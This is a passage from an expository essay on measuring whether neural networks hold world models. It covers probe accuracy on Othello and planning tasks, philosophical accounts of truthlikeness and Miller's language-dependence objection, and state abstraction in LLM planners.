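| Training plans | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | All valid actions ranked first, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeats | 99% | 36% | 53% |
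| Near-optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 59% |

The model that was best at ranking actions reached no goals with six blocks, although 72% of its plans contained only valid actions. The two models that ranked actions less well reached more than half the goals, and the difference between those two is well within the variation between training runs. The validity probes still worked well for all three models on the larger problems, so they did not predict which model would fail either. Planning requires more than identifying valid actions, and a random walk gives little practice in choosing actions that lead to a distant goal. Emami and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changed the plans, so it is unclear whether the models use the validity information that the probes can read.

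## Degrees of accuracy, truth and the choice of description

Some planners could not stack six blocks, although their activations still identified valid actions. These planners have a world model under some definitions but not others. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term has no precise definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg look for a simple function from a network's internal state to an image of the world, and they state their definition as an equation. The details of the equation determine how much partial success the definition allows.

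### A definition in the form of an equation

In their notation, $W$ is the world, for example an Othello match. An observation function $\alpha$ turns the world into the data $X$ that the network receives, here the list of moves. The network computes its activations $Z$ from the data by a function $f_1$, and its outputs $Y$ from the activations by a function $f_2$. $M$ is the simplified image of the world, such as the contents of the 64 squares. The function $\varphi_1$ takes a match to its true board, and $g$, usually a probe, takes the activations to a board. The activations contain a world model if

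$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

where ∘ means applying the functions one after another, starting from the right. One can get from a match to a board by looking at the squares, or by writing down the moves, running the network on them and applying the probe. The equation requires both routes to lead to the same board for every match.

Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For $g$, the class is usually the linear functions. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi_1$, because the real world rarely has a known mathematical form. Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand, though they accept that this class is vague. One of their examples is a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. In this example, $\varphi_1$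 is a person's judgment of the review, and $g$ reads the unit's value.

Taken literally, the equation is stricter than exact match on any sample of games, since a single wrong square in any possible game would make it false. An appendix rejects that reading because networks hardly ever compute anything perfectly. In the beaker experiments, for example, probes beat chance but made many errors. According to the appendix, it is reasonable to count such results as evidence of more than memorised statistics. But a network may combine a world model with heuristics, so an approximate fit is evidence only for a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour.

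The appendix does not choose a measure of approximation, and approximation also affects the other conditions. Strict equality makes it hard to show that a network has a world model, but easy to show that the data did not already contain one. The condition for a learned world model is that no comparably simple function $h$ of the data satisfies $h = g \circ f_1$. A shortcut that matched the probe's reading in 99.9% of games would still not equal it, so the world model would count as learned. If approximate equality is enough, one has to compare the probe's accuracy with that of the best shortcut, as Garg did with the Othello baseline that ignored captures.

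A world model can also be partial. It may determine only one aspect of the output, or it may be local, meaning that it works only for some inputs. A world model is causally complete if it determines the whole output, so that $\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$ for some function $\varphi_2$. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, and they speculate that general-purpose systems have at most local ones.

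### Maps and sentences

A map that puts a town two kilometres from its true position is slightly inaccurate, whereas people usually take a sentence such as "the town lies north of the river" to be simply true or false. Some philosophers explain mental representation by structural correspondence, which makes internal states more like maps than sentences. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In a rat's brain, for example, "place cells" each respond to one location, and cells for neighbouring locations excite each other strongly. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this approach to language models.

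Such a match can be better or worse, and on the common view that Williams describes, a system's success depends on how good the match is. A rat with a more accurate map should find short routes more often. Language models also contain matches of this kind. In BERT and two related models, the names of similar colours produce similar activations, though the agreement with a standard colour space is modest.

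Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, want to move the debate beyond the yes-or-no question of whether these models understand. They distinguish forming concepts, tracking the state of the world and finding principles that unify many facts. One reason to avoid a single verdict is that models often use several methods at once. To add 36 and 59, the language model Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. However, their scheme mostly replaces one yes-or-no question with three. It explains how Othello-GPT can track the board accurately using many local rules, but it gives no scale for comparing two networks that both track it.

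*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. A state can meet each requirement more or less well, even though the content of a belief is either true or false. The grade for accuracy applies to the whole collection of beliefs. If beliefs are all-or-nothing, accuracy means that many of them are true. If they come with probabilities, a score that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score, measures accuracy.

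Their earlier test shows why accuracy is not enough. Probes that had separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe that ignored "not" would score about this low. If it classified 80% of plain sentences correctly, it would classify only 20% of their negations correctly, or 50% of an equal mixture. The probes had apparently detected a property that coincided with truth in the original sentences, and a higher score on those sentences would not have exposed the mistake.

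### If everything has a world model to some degree

If no minimum accuracy were required, almost anything would count as having a world model. Linear probes on an untrained Othello network classify over 70% of squares correctly. Structural correspondences are even easier to find. Williams imagines that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. If correspondence were enough for representation, the frog would represent the asteroids.

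*From Tokens to States* (2026) treats every language model as a special case of a world model and cites the accurate Othello probes as support. If "world model" is used this broadly, it cannot distinguish the taxi network that learned a usable map from the networks that did not.

Williams requires the system to exploit the correspondence, rather than setting a minimum accuracy. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the outside structure. The asteroids fail this test because they don't affect how well a frog does anything.

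Williams cites an experiment as evidence that models can be sensitive to such relations. Adding one fixed vector to a language model's activations changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and from "China" to "Beijing", though the edit had no effect in 37% of cases. It is harder to show that success depends on the match. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard the news, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about the most likely next word, so whether it had failed would depend on its task.

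Requiring exploitation excludes the asteroids, but exploitation also comes in degrees. In the taxi network, for example, edits to the location worked more reliably at some intersections than at others. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) also cites an argument that models may be unable to use some of the representations they form while reading a prompt. A researcher who wants a pass-fail verdict therefore still needs a threshold for use, if not for accuracy. This is a limited problem, because people use the word "tall" without an exact threshold, and researchers can compare two networks on the same test without one.

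### Degrees of truth

A reading of an Othello board is in effect one long sentence saying that A1 is empty, A2 is black, and so on. If one part is false, the whole sentence is false. Philosophers who study truthlikeness ask whether one false statement can be nearer to the truth than another. Karl Popper, who began this work in the 1960s, wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity, even if false, is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's (quoted in Johansson, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, 2016). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) has a simpler example. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine planets" is false but much nearer the truth than "nine billion planets".

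Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false consequences without fewer true ones. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other false theory. Suppose a reading of a board includes the false claim that C4 is black. Adding the truth that D3 is empty also adds a falsehood, "C4 is black and D3 is empty". Removing an error also removes a truth. If the reading also includes the false claim that C5 is white, dropping the claim about C4 loses the consequence "if C5 is white, C4 is black", which logicians count as true because its first half is false.

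Scoring by square avoids this problem by counting only the 64 basic statements and ignoring their combinations. Tichý similarly measured the distance between two possible situations by counting the basic facts on which they differ. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "cold, rainy and windy" is at distance 1 and "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3.

The distance of a forecast that leaves facts open is the average distance of the situations it allows. "Hot and rainy" allows one situation with no errors and one with one error, so its distance is 0.5. "Hot, rainy and still" is false, with a distance of 1. "Hot or not hot" is true, but it allows all eight situations, and their average distance is 1.5. Oddie (1986) developed this measure further in *Likeness to truth*. On this measure, a detailed falsehood can be nearer to the truth than an empty truth. That seems right for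 probes too, since a board reading with one wrong square is more useful than one that answers "unknown" everywhere. Other ways of combining the distances give different rankings, and critics see no objective way to choose between them.

### What counts as one error

Miller objected that the number of errors depends on which facts one treats as basic. In his example, weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy. If the true weather is hot, rainy and windy, then in the new terms it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

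| Forecast | Errors | Same forecast in the new terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The order of the forecasts has reversed, although the forecasts themselves have not changed. The old terms can be defined using the new ones, just as the new ones were defined using the old, so the definitions give no reason to dismiss the new terms. For example, the weather is rainy if it is both hot and Minnesotan, or neither.

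The Othello labels "mine" and "yours" have this form, since a disc is "mine" if it is black on black's turn or white on white's. The table includes the player to move as a 65th fact, so that one can translate either description into the other.

| Reading of the opening position | Errors in black and white | Errors in mine and yours | Legal moves it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours right, wrong player to move | 1 | 5 | none of the 4 |
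| Colours swapped, wrong player to move | 5 | 1 | all 4 |
| Colours swapped, right player to move | 4 | 4 | none of the 4 |
| One white disc read as black, right player to move | 1 | 1 | 2 of the 4, plus an illegal one |

With 30 discs on the board, the reading with the right colours would have 1 error when the discs are described as black and white, but 31 when they are described as "mine" and "yours", because every disc would also be wrong.

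A reading of the board always gets the same score in "mine" and "yours" as in black and white if it has the right player to move. In Othello, the number of moves played usually settles whose turn it is, so a good probe will rarely get it wrong and its score will hardly depend on the labels. Linear probes did read "mine" and "yours" far better than black and white, but that difference is in which facts a linear probe can extract. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate a reading from one set of labels into the other without losing accuracy.

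Miller's objection does not apply to exact match, because a reading with every fact right in one description has every fact right in any equivalent one. It also does not apply to a graded score that uses the probability a probe gives to the true board as a whole. It does apply to a score that multiplies the probabilities of separate facts. Suppose a probe is certain of the colours of four discs but gives each player an even chance of moving next. In black and white, the product for the true board is 0.5. In "mine" and "yours", each disc's label depends on who moves next, so the four discs and the player to move each have a probability of 0.5, and the product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The probability of the whole board measures only the probe's confidence in the truth, not how close a wrong reading is to it.

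The accuracy of a map, like that of a sentence, depends on the choice of description. For example, whether the railway map with four cities squeezed together was accurate depends on whether order or distance matters. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that dependence on language affects every account of how to draw conclusions from evidence. If so, giving up partial credit would not remove the problem, since researchers would still have to generalise from the boards they tested to untested ones.

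### Replies to Miller

Some philosophers reply that certain properties are genuine and others artificial, and that only errors about the genuine ones should count. It is hard to know which properties are genuine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that causal relations might help to identify them. Researchers can test causal relations directly in neural networks, and changing the activations along the "mine" direction does change an Othello network's moves. Such a test identifies the description that suits the network, but this may not be the best description of the game, since a disc's colour is as real as anything else on the board and decides who wins.

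Tichý instead denied that the two descriptions of the weather mean the same thing. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" are neighbours because they differ in one fact, while their supposed translations differ in three. If a situation's identity depends partly on its neighbours, then the translations fail and the two counts of differences do not conflict. But then two forecasters could face the same weather with the same evidence, and one would be close to the truth while the other was far from it. This reply is hard to accept in Othello, because both descriptions specify the same discs on the same squares.

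The chess score of Harang and colleagues suggests a third reply, which is to grade a state by what can happen next. The set of legal moves does not depend on the names of the discs. In the opening position, the reading with the right colours and the wrong player allows none of the legal moves. The reading with both colours and player swapped allows all of them, and would do so for the rest of the game, because the rules treat the players alike. "Mine" and "yours" therefore give the more sensible count of errors when states are graded by legal moves, but black and white do when states are graded by which colour is ahead, since the swapped reading puts the wrong colour ahead whenever one side has more discs. Grading by consequences replaces the choice of basic facts with a choice of consequences, which at least has a natural basis in the task.

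### The part of the state that a task needs

Suppose four objects lie in three boxes, A, B and C. There are 3⁴, or 81, possible arrangements, but only 15 possible combinations of counts for Boxes A, B and C. A model that only has to report the counts does not need to track which object is where. If it tracks only the counts, it would do badly on an exact-match test of the full arrangement, even though it has all the information its task requires. However, it could not handle "move the key to Box C", because the counts do not show which box loses an object.

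Grouping states in this way is called state abstraction in reinforcement learning. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, used it to test what language models represent while they plan. Their task, RePlace, describes a row of containers, the objects in them and a desired arrangement. The model has to move left or right, grab objects and put them down. They compared four levels of detail:

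| Level | What it preserves | Facts it needs in RePlace |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state | everything | all facts, including the containers' names |
| World dynamics | the effects and rewards of every action | the agent's position, what it holds, and the current and desired place of every object |
| Action values | the best total reward possible after each action | the agent's position, what it holds, objects within reach, containers still to visit, next object |
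| Best policy | the best next action | next object and its direction |

If $\phi(s)$ is the group to which a state $s$ belongs, the level of action values requires that

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a) \text{ for every action } a$$

where $Q^*$ is the highest expected future reward after taking action $a$. The level of the best policy only requires the two states to have the same best action.

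Llama-2-13B reached the desired arrangement in 3% of problems with only a few examples in its prompt, and in 88% after fine-tuning. Mistral-7B's rates were 2% and 92%. The researchers then trained nonlinear probes on the activations from which the model predicts its next action. They scored each kind of fact by its recovery rate, which is the corrected score from the first section applied to the probe's F1, with negative values set to zero. The baseline is the F1 from guessing each answer as often as it occurs.

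In the fine-tuned models, the probes recovered most of the information about the next object and its direction, but only 15% to 20% of the information about the containers' names. Fine-tuning raised the recovery rates for the agent's position, the next object's direction and the containers still to visit by roughly 40 to 70 points, but raised the rates for the names and the objects' locations by less than 5. The models solved about nine problems in ten, but they would therefore have scored poorly on an exact match with the raw state. When the researchers changed the task so that a previously irrelevant fact mattered, the fine-tuned models represented that fact as well.

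Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that the models mostly discard the general state while they plan. This is true of the activations they probed, but not of the whole network. Probes recovered the names perfectly and the current locations at a rate of 96% from the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B's activations at the words for the objects and containers. This is weak evidence of tracking, since the prompt states the names and initial locations, and few objects move in the two to six actions each problem takes. But the planner can evidently look these facts up when they are needed. Probes recovered whether an object was within reach at a rate of 42% from the activations at those words alone, and 92% when they also had the activations used to predict the next action.

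They also suggest that the Othello results might reflect what the task needs instead of a general world model, because one can recover most of the board from the list of legal moves. This overstates how much one can recover, since with one empty square left there is at most one legal move, while the other 63 squares can hold many combinations of colours. But a network does need most of the board to predict legal moves through the rest of a game, so Othello is a poor test of whether networks represent more than their task requires.

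A tester can also measure directly how much each fact matters. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that replace the raw text of their interactions with a small set of fields. For finding and moving household objects, the fields include the agent's location, the places it has searched and what it is carrying. The fields for all tasks fell into eight groups, and hiding a group significantly lowered success for seven of the eight, by up to 36.1 percentage points. A tester could use such drops to weight errors in a partly correct state. The weights would apply only to the tasks tested, and they would be too low for any fact that the agent can work out from another field.
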